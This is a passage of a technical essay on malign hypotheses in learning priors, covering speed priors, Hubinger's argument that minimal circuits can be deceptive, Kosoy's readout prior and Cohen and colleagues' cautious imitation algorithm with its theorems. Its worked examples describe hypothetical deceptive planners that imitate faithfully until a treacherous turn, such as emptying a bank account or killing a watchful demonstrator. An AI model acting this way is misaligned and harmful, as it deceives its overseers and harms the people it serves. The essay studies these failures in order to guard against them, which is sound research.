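Suppose a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one but takes 2^90 steps to reproduce the record, while the true one takes 2^30. Under the universal prior, the malign program has 2^100 times the weight of the true one. Dividing by running time reduces this 100-bit advantage by 60 bits, so the malign program still leads by 40 bits, or about a trillion to one. Schmidhuber's version leaves a larger lead of 140 bits, because it doubles the 100-bit advantage before subtracting the 60.

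A harsher prior could divide each program's weight by its running time raised to a power c. The malign program then leads by 100 − 60c bits, so the true program has more weight once c exceeds 5/3.

| Weight of a program with length ℓ and running time t | Lead of the malign program |
|---|---|
| 2^-ℓ (universal prior) | 100 bits |
| 2^-2ℓ / t (Schmidhuber) | 140 bits |
| 2^-ℓ / t (Filan and colleagues) | 40 bits |
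| 2^-ℓ / t² | −20 bits |
| 2^-ℓ / t³ | −80 bits |

At −20 bits, the malign-to-true ratio is about one in a million.

The penalty for computing time also applies to honest programs. Suppose an accurate model of the demonstrator takes 2^60 computing steps and a crude one of the same length takes 2^20. If the prior divides by t², the accurate model starts 80 bits behind. It catches up after 80 demonstrator actions to which it assigns twice the probability that the crude model does. This happens quickly if the models disagree often, but if they disagree only in rare emergencies, the imitator will rely on the crude model until it has observed the demonstrator handle dozens of them.

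A prior could also penalize each step by a fixed number of bits. At 10^-20 bits per step, the malign program loses about 12 million bits, while the true program and the accurate but slow one each lose less than a tenth of a bit. This works like a soft time limit at around 10^20 steps. It is very effective in the example, but only because the limit happens to fall between the running times of the honest programs and that of the malign one.

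Choosing the limit is the hard part. In 2019, Michael Cohen proposed an agent whose prior had an adjustable penalty on computing steps, and Wei Dai questioned whether any setting would be both safe and useful. With a very large penalty, the leading model guesses at random. As the penalty falls, the models improve, and at some point a malign one may become the leading model. Cohen suggested starting with a large penalty and reducing it gradually. Dai replied that without knowing how wide the safe range was, or whether it existed, someone could still reduce the penalty too far.

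Dai also noted that accuracy eventually outweighs any fixed penalty on computing time, because evidence keeps accumulating. Cohen answered that the penalty only has to outweigh the advantage of being shorter when two programs predict equally well. That is the right comparison for a malign hypothesis, but it leaves open whether malign programs are slow enough for the penalty to matter.

### What the speed prior guarantees

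Filan and colleagues prove that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total prior probability of at most 1/t. By the same reasoning, programs that take more than t steps to print a given record together contribute at most 1/t to its weight. If every simulated civilisation needs more than 2^90 steps, their combined weight is at most 2^-90, however many there are. The true program in the example has a weight of 2^-(length + 30), so the bound guarantees that it outweighs them only if it is shorter than 60 bits, and nobody expects a model of a human to be that short.

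A second result concerns what happens as the record grows. Suppose the true program prints the first n symbols in f(n) steps. The total weight of the programs that take at least g(n) steps, relative to the true program, is at most

2^(length of the true program) × f(n) / g(n)

If g grows faster than f, this tends to zero, so the slower programs eventually stop mattering. But if the true program is a million bits long, the bound guarantees nothing until the slower programs take more than 2^1,000,000 times as long. The bound also never rules out a program that is slower by only a constant factor.

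A penalty for computing time also doesn't exclude a program that does all its extra work at the start. Suppose the malign program takes 2^90 steps to evolve a civilisation and then 2^30 steps for each action, while the true program takes only the 2^30 steps per action. After one action, the penalty puts the malign program 60 bits behind. After about a million actions (2^20), the true program has used 2^50 steps, and the difference is only 40 bits. After 2^60 actions, it is one bit. Good data therefore slowly raise the malign program's share, whereas under the universal prior they would leave the ratio between the two programs unchanged.

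The time penalty is more useful against a program that does most of its computing late. The formula counts the steps needed to print each new action, so a program that starts a huge search at its treacherous turn loses weight at that step. This would greatly reduce the weight of the reward-maximising twins from the second case, which begin a brute-force search when their trigger occurs, but it would barely affect a program that only stores a harmful action and a date.

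As a predictor, the variant does nearly as well as the universal prior on data that some program can generate reasonably fast. "Reasonably fast" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Let L be the expected loss, over n steps, of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The speed prior's expected loss is higher by at most

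2D + 2√(L × D)

where D grows in proportion to log n. If the data are deterministic and correct predictions incur no loss, L is zero and only 2D remains. For a 50-bit program that takes n² steps to print n symbols, the limit is about 125 errors in the first million steps and 180 in the first trillion. The corresponding limit for the universal prior doesn't grow at all. The speed prior therefore has an even weaker guarantee against a late error than the classical bounds gave.

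Filan and colleagues could prove a similar bound for Schmidhuber's version only when the data are deterministic. When a demonstrator makes random choices, a program that reproduces the record has to include the bits that specify those choices, and Schmidhuber's version counts these bits twice. The resulting bound can grow as fast as the record, which makes it useless. Filan and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in Schmidhuber's prior and not merely in their proof.

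Both priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but neither is practical. Known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant. No polynomial-time method can exist for either. If one existed, a program could run it at each step and output the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the method should make few errors on it, but every prediction would be wrong.

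### Fast reasoning inside a slow world

Beings inside a hypothesis can predict us without simulating our physics in full. In the exchange about Cohen's agent, Paul Christiano argued that they could work out the laws of physics and then use that knowledge to design fast approximations. Such approximations contain many learned shortcuts, so a program that stores them directly is long, and may be much longer than one containing a reasoner that derives them.

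Some made-up numbers show how the charge for time can favour the reasoner:

| Program | Length in bits | Running time | Total charge in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the physics exactly | 200 | 2^1,000,000 | 1,000,200 |
| Stores a fast approximation | 10,000 | 2^30 | 10,030 |
| Contains a reasoner that derives the approximation | 1,000 | 2^60 | 1,060 |

Under the universal prior, the exact simulation would easily have the most posterior weight. The penalty on computing time rules it out, and the program that replaces it contains something that thinks.

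Cohen replied that "do science" is a short instruction that involves no treachery, so an honest program could contain the same reasoner. He and Christiano had the same disagreement about planners, and penalizing computing time doesn't settle it.

Cohen thought the beings would be slower, because they have to run their prediction method on a computer inside a simulated world, whereas an honest program runs it directly. He was 97% confident that this would at least double the running time, and 75% confident that evolving life would slow the program down egregiously. Under the formula of Filan and colleagues, however, doubling the running time adds a penalty of only one bit. Christiano added that the beings might avoid the slowdown altogether if the program simulating their world has an exploitable bug, which they could use to run their own code at full speed. Dai noted that some kinds of machine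 don't allow this, and suggested that an engineer could define the prior using one of those.

A hypothesis might not need to simulate the beings. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a program that reasons abstractly about what aliens would probably do, and argues that such reasoning can be short and fast. A commenter doubted this because the program would still have to find out what message the aliens had chosen.

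Demski tried to show that malign optimisers cannot have much weight in the speed prior, though he calls his argument "very fake". The penalty for computing time does remove the advantage of some kinds of search. A brute-force search through all n-bit answers takes about 2^n steps, so its penalty is about n bits, the same as for writing down the answer. But a commenter on *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* pointed out that good search methods can be both short and fast, such as Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. If intelligence depended on solving problems with no such shortcuts, every intelligent program would be enormously long or slow, and the commenter thought that unlikely.

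### What changes for neural networks

A standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation per pass, so it cannot contain a program that has to simulate the history of a universe. It could still contain a learned optimiser, a search process that arose during training. Would a shortage of computing time make such an optimiser less likely?

One participant in an online discussion of imitation learning argued that a speed prior is less favourable to learned optimisers than a simplicity prior is. To find better predictions than the training process does, a learned optimiser has to beat gradient descent using only the computing time available when the finished network runs, which is much less than training uses. Gradient descent is simple to describe but needs a vast amount of computation. There are many simple ways to turn computation into good optimisation, but few of them run quickly.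 The participant therefore considered a speed prior a better guide than a simplicity prior to how easily a learned optimiser could arise.

The other side replied that a planner adds little to the computation needed to model a human brain and doesn't have to resemble gradient descent. Only an extreme penalty would exclude it, and such a penalty might also prevent the network from learning or generalising well. A third participant pointed out that training doesn't normally reward a network for being fast, beyond requiring that the computation fit into the network.

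This last point also limits what we can infer from a speed prior about existing networks. In a 2024 debate, a critic of these arguments said that deep learning searches over the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed in advance, so priors over programs of varying length and speed are irrelevant. Hubinger answered that one can restrict the analysis to programs of fixed size, and the critic asked for an example. The argument from computing time therefore seems best read as a reason to expect fewer learned optimisers rather than a calculation of their weight.

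### Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive

Christiano thought the only good arguments for penalizing computation applied when running time was all that mattered, because one could then rule out reasoning entirely. Christiano (2018) had already posed a clean version of the question in *Open question*, asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his term for a program with its own goals that predicts well only while doing so serves those goals.

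A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates with no loops. A computer program can reuse the same line of code a billion times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each operation. A circuit's size therefore measures the total work as well as the length of the description. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would be safe, because if a daemon concludes by reasoning that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could do so without the reasoning.

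This is difficult to prove. The natural approach is to take a circuit that contains a daemon and remove the unnecessary part, but the parts could be too entangled to separate. The daemon might even be encrypted so that no efficient method could simplify the circuit. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. His construction has four steps.

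1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit that does well on average works by learning. For each task, it searches for a good policy and then runs the policy it finds. One task might be to classify an image after seeing some labelled examples.
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine everything into one large task, which begins by picking one of the original tasks at random. The circuit then faces only that task, with its usual actions and rewards.
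4. A policy's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the original tasks. The smallest circuit that reaches a given score on the large task is therefore the same circuit as before, and it is deceptive whenever the bad task comes up.

Christiano's intuition fails here because the search that takes the least computing time doesn't select for the policy that runs fastest. It will probably find whichever policy is easiest to reach, which may well be a short program with a simple goal. The problem then lies in that policy rather than in the outer circuit, which is searching for a policy that works.

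The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions in the first two steps. A commenter on the post observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so any other property could replace it. If the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, so does the smallest circuit for the combined task. The result is therefore only as plausible as the claim that small circuits sometimes search and sometimes find something deceptive.

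Another commenter doubted that a small circuit would search at all. If skipping unnecessary work removes deception, it should also remove the search and leave only its result. For a few tasks, the smallest circuit could store the answers. Hubinger agreed, but expected a learning algorithm to be smaller once there were enough tasks. If the algorithm takes a billion gates and each stored solution takes ten thousand, the algorithm is smaller for more than 100,000 tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. With enough such functions, it is hard to imagine a stored list that is smaller than a general method like gradient descent.

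Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question, though he didn't think it ruled out penalties on computation. If the outer search is safe and the trouble comes only from an unsafe search inside it, one could try to reward the model for using the safe kind of search internally as well. A person who knows why penalised search is safer will trust a forecast more if the model behind it came from such a search, and their evaluations will push the system towards using it. Christiano was unsure whether this could work at every level. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of the debate, treats this as the central problem for speed priors and describes an attempt to study it with a simple inner search that runs many programs in turn. The results were too erratic to suggest a rule.

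### Combining speed with simplicity

A prior based on speed alone favours giant tables of memorised answers, so any usable version has to reward simplicity too. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) asks which kinds of planner a mixture would favour, and compares three:

- an honest planner that stores a good approximation of the training objective and pursues it;
- a simple deceptive planner that stores only a short goal of its own and works out, each time it runs, what the training objective is and why it should comply;
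- a fast deceptive planner that stores the training objective and a test for whether training has ended, and switches to its own goal if the test succeeds.

The fast deceptive planner is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so training that picks the single best program should never choose it. A Bayes mixture still gives it a small weight. If the test and the extra goal add 30 bits to its length and 1% to its running time, that weight is about 2^-30 of the honest planner's, which is enough for the optimiser in the second case to exploit.

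The simple deceptive planner is the more serious rival, because it saves the bits that describe the objective and uses extra time instead. The post argues that storing a fact should usually incur a smaller penalty than rediscovering it, since a search has to consider several wrong answers. Whether that holds depends entirely on how many bits the prior subtracts for time. In the example from the third case, the deceptive planner's shorter goal gave it a lead of 100 bits. If it takes ten times as long to run, the formula of Filan and colleagues penalizes it by 3.3 bits. It would have to run 2^100 times as long to lose its advantage. The post's conclusion therefore requires a far steeper time penalty than that of any speed prior with proven error bounds.

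Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, objects that knowing a suitable charge exists helps little if nobody knows how to find it. He also points out that memory weakens the case, because a planner that can save its conclusions has to work out the training objective only once, and can then look it up almost as quickly as an honest planner would. The 2022 post accepts this limit and recommends that developers avoid giving models memory that persists between episodes.

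It also matters whether the prior penalizes the longest run or the average. Suppose it only limits the longest run, to 1,000 steps, and an easy input needs 100. A planner can use the other 900 steps to think about whether anyone is watching. The review credits Paul Colognese with arguing that penalizing average time is safer, because it discourages wasted steps on every input.

The 2022 post proposes training a network with very few steps per action and increasing the number only until it performs well. An honest planner should perform well first, since a deceptive one has to do the same work and more. According to the review, this method would take too much computation to compete with ordinary training, and a single increase might make both kinds of planner possible at once.

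Fast programs can also generalise badly. In one of Hubinger's examples, a model learns to predict spheres bouncing around a box. During training, each sphere collides only with its neighbours. The simplest program handles collisions between any two spheres, but the fastest checks only neighbours, and it fails once the spheres mix. An imitator could similarly learn a model of the demonstrator that leaves out considerations that have not yet mattered. More varied data would help, as Hubinger says, but the data often lack the cases that matter most for safety.

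Hubinger liked circuit size as a compromise because it fixes the balance between speed and simplicity, leaving nothing to tune. In 2022, he had no strong reason to think this balance was right or wrong, but he thought that moving towards speed would probably make systems safer, though perhaps less capable. By 2024, he had concluded that circuit priors don't get rid of deceptive planners.

### Simple physics with a cheap readout

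Vanessa Kosoy's proposal applies the two kinds of charge to different parts of a hypothesis. In the first case, simulated beings gained their advantage from the bits needed to locate the demonstrator's actions within a simulated world. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggests a prior that allows for a long description of that location, provided it is cheap to compute. One can draw a hypothesis from this prior as follows:

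1. Draw a program h from the universal prior. This is the "physics", which should be short but may be slow.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often gives large values, such as one proportional to n^-(1 + α) with α close to zero.
3. Draw a finite automaton with n states at random. This is a very simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between its states according to a fixed table.
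4. Feed the output of h into the automaton. What comes out is the prediction.

The automaton is the readout, the part that turns a world into a stream of data. It may be very large, because automata drawn from the prior tend to be large anyway. Kosoy hoped that beings who make their message easy to locate would therefore gain no advantage over an honest explanation with a complicated readout. She thought this could become a theorem stating that two agents who share this prior, live in the same universe and have roughly the same information should reach similar conclusions as α approaches zero.

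Christiano had tried something similar and run into trouble with "giant" universes, which run every possible computation. Their physics is trivial, and the readout selects the desired computation, apparently without lowering the hypothesis's prior probability. Kosoy replied that the selection does lower it. Suppose selecting an n-bit program requires a particular pattern of n states inside an automaton of m states, where m is much larger than n. There are about m^n ways to place the pattern. Each state in the pattern has two transitions, one for each possible input bit, and each transition is right with probability 1/m. The chance of finding the pattern somewhere is therefore about m^n × m^-2n = m^-n. With n = 100 and m = 1024, that is 2^-1000, compared with 2^-100 for writing the program into the physics.

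This deals with giant universes, but it seems to make the original aim harder to achieve. If an honest explanation needs a particular readout with many states, the same calculation makes that readout very improbable too, and beings whose message is easier to read would regain their advantage. To avoid this, many different automata would have to work equally well as honest readouts, and Kosoy's sketch doesn't show that they would.

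Christiano objected more broadly that the proposal was an attempt to write down the "right" universal prior, and that the readout is only one of several places where a prior can go wrong. Others include the choice of programming language and the failure to take account of which decisions matter. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless. A flaw gives extra weight to beings whose own universe fits it, but those beings will tend to share the bias and aim at other universes that fit it, which makes them worse at predicting ours. Christiano expected attackers to notice such mistakes instead of sharing them. He preferred a learner that can recognise any improvement on its prior that beings inside a hypothesis could recognise, so that nobody has to find all the flaws in advance. He allowed that a nearly right prior might bring the malign-to-true ratio down to a manageable level, but he still found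 the approach frightening because an attacker could exploit any remaining gap.

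## A fifth case: an imitator that acts only when its leading hypotheses agree

A safer prior helps only if someone can find one, and nobody knows the malign-to-true ratio under any realistic prior. The algorithm in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* keeps the prior and changes how the imitator uses its posterior. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator to choose the rest of the time. It can then stay safe even when malign hypotheses outweigh the truth, up to a limit the designer sets, because one honest hypothesis among the leaders is enough to block a harmful action.

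### The top set, the minimum and the query

At each step, the imitator ranks its hypotheses from the highest posterior weight to the lowest. The top set contains the ones it takes seriously. The hypothesis in n-th place, πₙ, belongs to this set if

w(πₙ | h) ≥ α × [w(π₁ | h) + w(π₂ | h) + … + w(πₙ | h)]

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses in advance. For each action a, the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it:

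p(a) = minimum of π(a | h) over all π in the top set

The imitator takes action a by itself with probability p(a). If the members disagree at all, these minima add up to less than one. The remainder,

θ = 1 − sum of p(a) over all actions

is the probability of a query, in which the demonstrator chooses the action. The weights change only after a query.

The top set never has more than 1/α members, because the hypothesis in nth place has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. A smaller α lets in more hypotheses, so the imitator is safer but queries for longer.

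How small α has to be depends on how much weight the hypotheses ranked above the truth have. If together they weigh r times as much as the truth, the truth is in the top set as long as α is at most 1/(1 + r). With α at one in a million, malign hypotheses could outweigh the truth by 999,999 to 1 and the imitator still wouldn't act on them when the truth disagreed. An imitator that used the Bayes mixture would almost certainly follow them. But if the ratio is 2^100, as Paul Christiano thought quite possible, α has to be below 2^-100.

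### One step by hand

Suppose an imitator handles refund requests. It can pay the refund, refuse it, or empty the company's bank account, which the person it learns from would never do. Three hypotheses remain, and α is 0.05.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Pay | Refuse | Empty the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malign, before its turn | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| True | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Harmless but inaccurate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
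| Minimum | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

All three belong to the top set, since even the lightest has a weight of 0.1, which is above 0.05 times the total. The minima add up to 0.8, so the imitator pays with probability 50%, refuses with probability 30% and queries with the remaining 20%. Suppose it pays without querying, so the weights stay the same.

At the next request, the malign hypothesis switches to predicting with certainty that the demonstrator will empty the account. It gives no probability to paying or refusing, and the other two hypotheses give none to emptying the account. The minimum for each of the three actions is therefore zero, so the imitator has to query. If the demonstrator pays, that rules out the malign hypothesis, and the true hypothesis then holds 81% of the weight. The switch has led to one query and no harm, whereas the Bayes mixture would have emptied the account with a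 probability of 60%, and MAP would have done so with certainty.

A malign hypothesis could raise the chance of refusal more subtly by predicting paying with probability 0.2 and refusing with probability 0.8. The minima are then 0.2 and 0.3, so the imitator queries half the time. Including the demonstrator's choices when queried, the chance of a refusal is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 45%, compared with 30% if the demonstrator had acted alone. In general, while the truth is in the top set, the imitator takes any action at most 1 + θ times as often as the demonstrator would. A malign hypothesis can therefore shift probability among actions the demonstrator might take anyway, but it can't double the chance of any of them in one step or introduce new ones.

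### What the five theorems guarantee

Earlier theorems about imitation learning assumed an environment that restarts, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems without that assumption. All of them require the true hypothesis to be among those considered. Let w be its prior weight, let |A| be the number of possible actions, and let

s = |A| × α^-3 × (24/w + 12)

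Theorem 2 matters most for malign hypotheses, and the classical error bounds offered no similar guarantee. Under the theorem, the truth stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that is at least 99.9%. While the truth is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action that the truth gives zero probability. So the chance that it ever takes such an action is at most α/w, no matter how many malign hypotheses there are or when they turn harmful.

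The theorem follows from comparing the truth T with a rival π. When the demonstrator takes action a, the rival's weight relative to the truth is multiplied by π(a)/T(a). The demonstrator takes a with probability T(a), so the average factor is the sum of T(a) × π(a)/T(a), which is at most one. A rival can therefore gain on the truth by luck, but not on average. The same is true of all the rivals combined, so the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w, never rises on average. Because this inverse is also positive, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the truth's posterior weight is above α, which is enough to put it in the top set.

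In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger suggested that malign hypotheses might cooperate by imitating perfectly until they had pushed the truth out of the top set, then all defecting at once. But perfect imitation leaves every ratio of weights unchanged, so it can't push the truth out on its own. Michael Cohen replied that if α is low enough, the truth never leaves the top set, and if α is too high, the truth leaves before long.

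Theorem 1 limits the queries by showing that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s. The imitator may go on querying forever, but less and less often. In the first t steps, the expected number of queries is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), which is a shrinking share of t. Cohen argued in the discussion that rare queries can still stop a betrayal that could come at any moment, because a betrayal creates the disagreement that triggers a query.

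Theorem 3 covers the actions that the imitator chooses by itself. While the truth is in the top set, no p(a) exceeds the truth's probability for a, so the shortfalls add up to θ. The imitator's choices therefore approach the demonstrator's as queries become rare. If the truth never leaves the top set, the expected sum of the cubed gaps is at most s/(1 − α/w).

The last two theorems, which concern whole sequences of events, assume that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Cohen and colleagues call this condition fairness. Vanessa Kosoy objected in the 2021 discussion that a person's action and a machine's identical action are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

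Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence between what happens under the imitator and what would have happened under the demonstrator. If the truth stays in the top set, the divergence over t steps is at most

s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

This grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per step tends to zero. The direction of the divergence is just as important, because the imitator is the first argument, unlike in ordinary training, and any finite value therefore rules out the imitator doing anything the demonstrator would never do.

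By Theorem 5, events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Let q be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator always acts, and let X = t² × s / (27q). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the truth stays in the top set is at most

t² × s / [log X − 3 log log(1 + X^(1/3))]³

This bound goes to zero as q does, but only about as fast as 1/(log 1/q)³. The proof multiplies the factors of 1 + θ from each step and has to allow for strange events in which querying lasts much longer than usual. Cohen and colleagues value the theorem because it doesn't assume a limit on how bad an event can be. People may have a very good reason for keeping an event's chance at one in a billion, and raising that chance to 1% could be far worse than raising another event's chance from 1% to 2%.

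### Why the bounds grow with the fourth power of 1/w

The dominant part of s is 24/(α³ × w). Theorem 2 is useful only if α is well below w, and Cohen and colleagues recommend making it a few orders of magnitude smaller. If α is w/1000, the dominant part is 24 billion divided by w⁴. Halving the truth's prior weight, and α with it, multiplies the bound by 16.

The proof accounts for the four powers as follows:

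1. Take a mixture of only the n heaviest hypotheses. Its summed squared error is at most 6/w + 3. As with MAP, the bound grows with 1/w, because the truth may not be among those n at first.
2. The imitator uses a minimum, so every member of the top set has to predict well, not just their mixture. A member may make up as little as a fraction α of the mixture, in which case its own error can be about 1/α times as large as the mixture's. Squaring the error gives 1/α².
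3. The top set can have 1/α members, and the proof adds up their errors. This gives the last factor of 1/α.

These errors are squared, but Theorem 1 has a cube because the imitator sees the demonstrator's action only when it queries. It observes a disagreement of size θ with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ to the sum.

Cohen and colleagues call the fourth power disappointing and don't know whether it reflects the algorithm or only their proof. To reduce its effect, they suggest letting the demonstrator choose every action during a training period, then using the posterior at the end as a new prior. If each action refuted half of the remaining weight, 40 actions would raise w from 2^-50 to 2^-10, and 1/w⁴ would fall from 2^200 to 2^40. But if malign hypotheses that match the truth throughout training outweigh the truth by r to 1, no amount of training can raise w above 1/(1 +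 r).

### A travel agency with half a million hypotheses

To illustrate the algorithm, Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and photogenic food. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A hypothesis specifies all twelve probabilities, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses.

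The simulation ran for 2^15 (32,768) steps. At each step, the first client needed a recommendation with probability 1/4, and the other two with probability 1/16 each. A client left for good if some other set of probabilities fitted the recommendations so far more than 100 times better than the right set did. One wrong "no" could be enough to make a client leave, since some clients always insist on a Michelin star.

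With α at 10^-14, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries over 20 random seeds, and no client left. That is about 1.5% of all steps, or 4% of the steps on which a client needed something. At step 1000 of one run, the leading hypothesis gave a certain combination of features for the second client a probability of 22%, while others in the top set ranged from 11% to 44%. The imitator cautiously used the lowest value, 11%, and added the difference to its probability of querying.

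The imitator did far better than the theorems guarantee. With 17 possible actions, including doing nothing, and equal starting weight on every hypothesis, s is about 2 × 10^50, while the sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator queried every time. Theorem 5 is weaker still. It guarantees that an event has a probability below 1% under the imitator only if its probability under the demonstrator is smaller than 10^-(10^20). Theorem 2 gives a much stronger guarantee here, that the chance of the truth ever leaving the top set is at most about five in a billion.

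The simulation provides little evidence about malign hypotheses, since none of its half-million hypotheses was malign. Each hypothesis behaved in a fixed way, so ordinary data was enough to tell them apart. The true hypothesis was included by construction, and anyone choosing α could calculate w exactly. The simulation is evidence that the imitator can learn from few queries when the false hypotheses are mistaken but not malign.

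### Ten billion policies that turn together

Koen Holtman, a participant in the 2021 discussion, tried to construct a case where the method fails. A human demonstrator works alone with the imitator and keeps a hammer to smash it if it misbehaves. Each hypothesis except the true one is a planner with its own goal and a good model of the situation. Each planner works out that it should imitate the human exactly, to avoid the hammer, until the human is distracted enough to kill. At that moment, they all predict the same lethal action, because each must remove the human before it can pursue its own goal.

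Holtman supposed there were 10^10 hypotheses with equal prior weights. Because they all predict the same actions until the critical moment, their posterior weights are equal too. If 1/α is at least 10^10, the top set contains all of them. Otherwise, the imitator breaks ties arbitrarily to choose 1/α hypotheses, so the true one is included only by chance.

| α | Size of the top set | Chance that it includes the truth | Lower bound from Theorem 2 |
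|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10,000 | one in a million | none |
| 10^-9 | 1 billion | 10% | none |
| 10^-11 | all 10 billion | 100% | 90% |

With α at 10^-4, the imitator almost certainly kills the demonstrator. Every member of the top set agrees, so there is no query. With α at 10^-11, the true hypothesis gives the lethal action zero probability, the minima are all zero, and the imitator queries. The human then does something harmless, and all 9,999,999,999 malign hypotheses drop out together. (If they had turned one at a time instead, each could have forced its own query.)

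Holtman accepted that the method works when α is below the truth's prior weight, and said this was much better than he had first thought. He noted that for larger values of α, the designer has to find a prior that favours the truth over the traitors, which raises again the disagreements about description length. The example fits Theorem 2 exactly, and shows what happens when a designer raises α to make fewer queries.

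Holtman also asked what the imitator would learn after a successful betrayal had killed the demonstrator. A dead demonstrator does nothing in response to every later query, so only hypotheses that predict inaction survive. Holtman concluded that the learner would come to believe the demonstrator had always intended to die. That seems too strong, since a policy can depend on the whole history, and "make paperclips while alive, then do nothing" fits all the data equally well. But he was right that later convergence is not reassuring, because an imitator can come to predict a demonstrator perfectly after killing it.

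### Repairing the KL penalty

Another participant objected that an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers would have a strong incentive to use something else. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one way to outperform the demonstrator, but the second case showed that an optimiser can exploit the small weight that a Bayesian imitator gives to reward-seeking twins of its hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper with Bengio and Russell, propose keeping the penalty but replacing the Bayes mixture with the minimum over the top set.

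Write ν for this cautious imitator and μ for the demonstrator. Their Theorem 4 states that, while the truth is in the top set, any policy π within a given KL budget of ν is also within that budget of μ. The proof takes one line. The minimum is never larger than the truth's own probability, so ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action, and therefore

KL(π‖ν) = average of log[π(a)/ν(a)] ≥ average of log[π(a)/μ(a)] = KL(π‖μ)

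The penalty is now at least as strict as if the designers had known the demonstrator's policy and used it directly. In the example from the first section, the mixture gave a harmful action a probability of 1/1025, so an optimiser could take that action with certainty at a divergence of about 6.9 nats. The minimum gives the action a probability of zero, so no finite divergence budget allows it.

Twins are harmless under this rule because adding a hypothesis to the top set can only lower the minima. Considering more possibilities therefore makes the rule stricter, whereas it makes a Bayes mixture more permissive. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as going from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

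Doubt also uses up the budget. In the refund example before the betrayal, the minima added up to 0.8. An agent that always chooses an action at such a step has a divergence of at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, so a budget of 20 nats would last for at most about 90 such steps. When the minima are all zero, every action has an infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the agent to leave some of its probability unused and refuse to act, ideally by asking a human to choose. They suggest giving refusals a utility of zero, so that the agent acts whenever the constraint permits.

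They cite the 2022 result on diminishing queries as a reason to hope the agent won't need help for long. That result is about an imitator that queries with exactly the leftover probability θ. An optimiser can use part of its budget to avoid asking, and then it learns nothing about the disagreement, so we can't assume the same bound applies.

The repair also limits what the agent can achieve. The agent could combine ordinary human actions into an unusually good plan, but it could not take any action that a plausible model of the demonstrator rules out. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best. They have not tested the idea experimentally, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator with a practical amount of computation. They think an ensemble of models might be a first step, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible.

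### When no hypothesis is true

All these guarantees depend on realizability. Cohen and colleagues admit that the assumption is infeasible in many settings, since a computer model of a person will always differ from the person somewhere. They have no general advice on how to estimate w, which the designer needs to choose α. Ebtekar and Cohen make the corresponding assumption for their newer agent, whose prior has to include the true environment.

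A small example shows how much can go wrong. Suppose the demonstrator opens each letter with "Hello" or "Dear" with equal probability, and the imitator has two hypotheses. The benign one gives "Hello" a probability of 2/3, while the malign one gives it 1/3 and is otherwise identical until its treacherous turn. Both are wrong about the greeting, which has nothing to do with safety.

Each greeting the imitator observes doubles the weight of one hypothesis relative to the other, so the gap between them moves one bit up or down at random. With α at 10^-14, a hypothesis leaves the top set when it falls 47 bits behind. This takes 47², or about 2,200, observed greetings on average, and half the time the benign hypothesis is the one that leaves. The malign hypothesis is then alone in the top set, so disagreement is impossible. The imitator stops querying, its weights never change again, and nothing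 will block the later betrayal.

A smaller α only delays this. If the limit is k bits, the average wait is about k² greetings. Theorem 2 would have ruled the problem out if a third hypothesis had given "Hello" a probability of 1/2, because no rival can gain on the true hypothesis on average. But when every hypothesis is wrong, a good one can lose its place among the leading hypotheses because a malign one predicted something trivial better.

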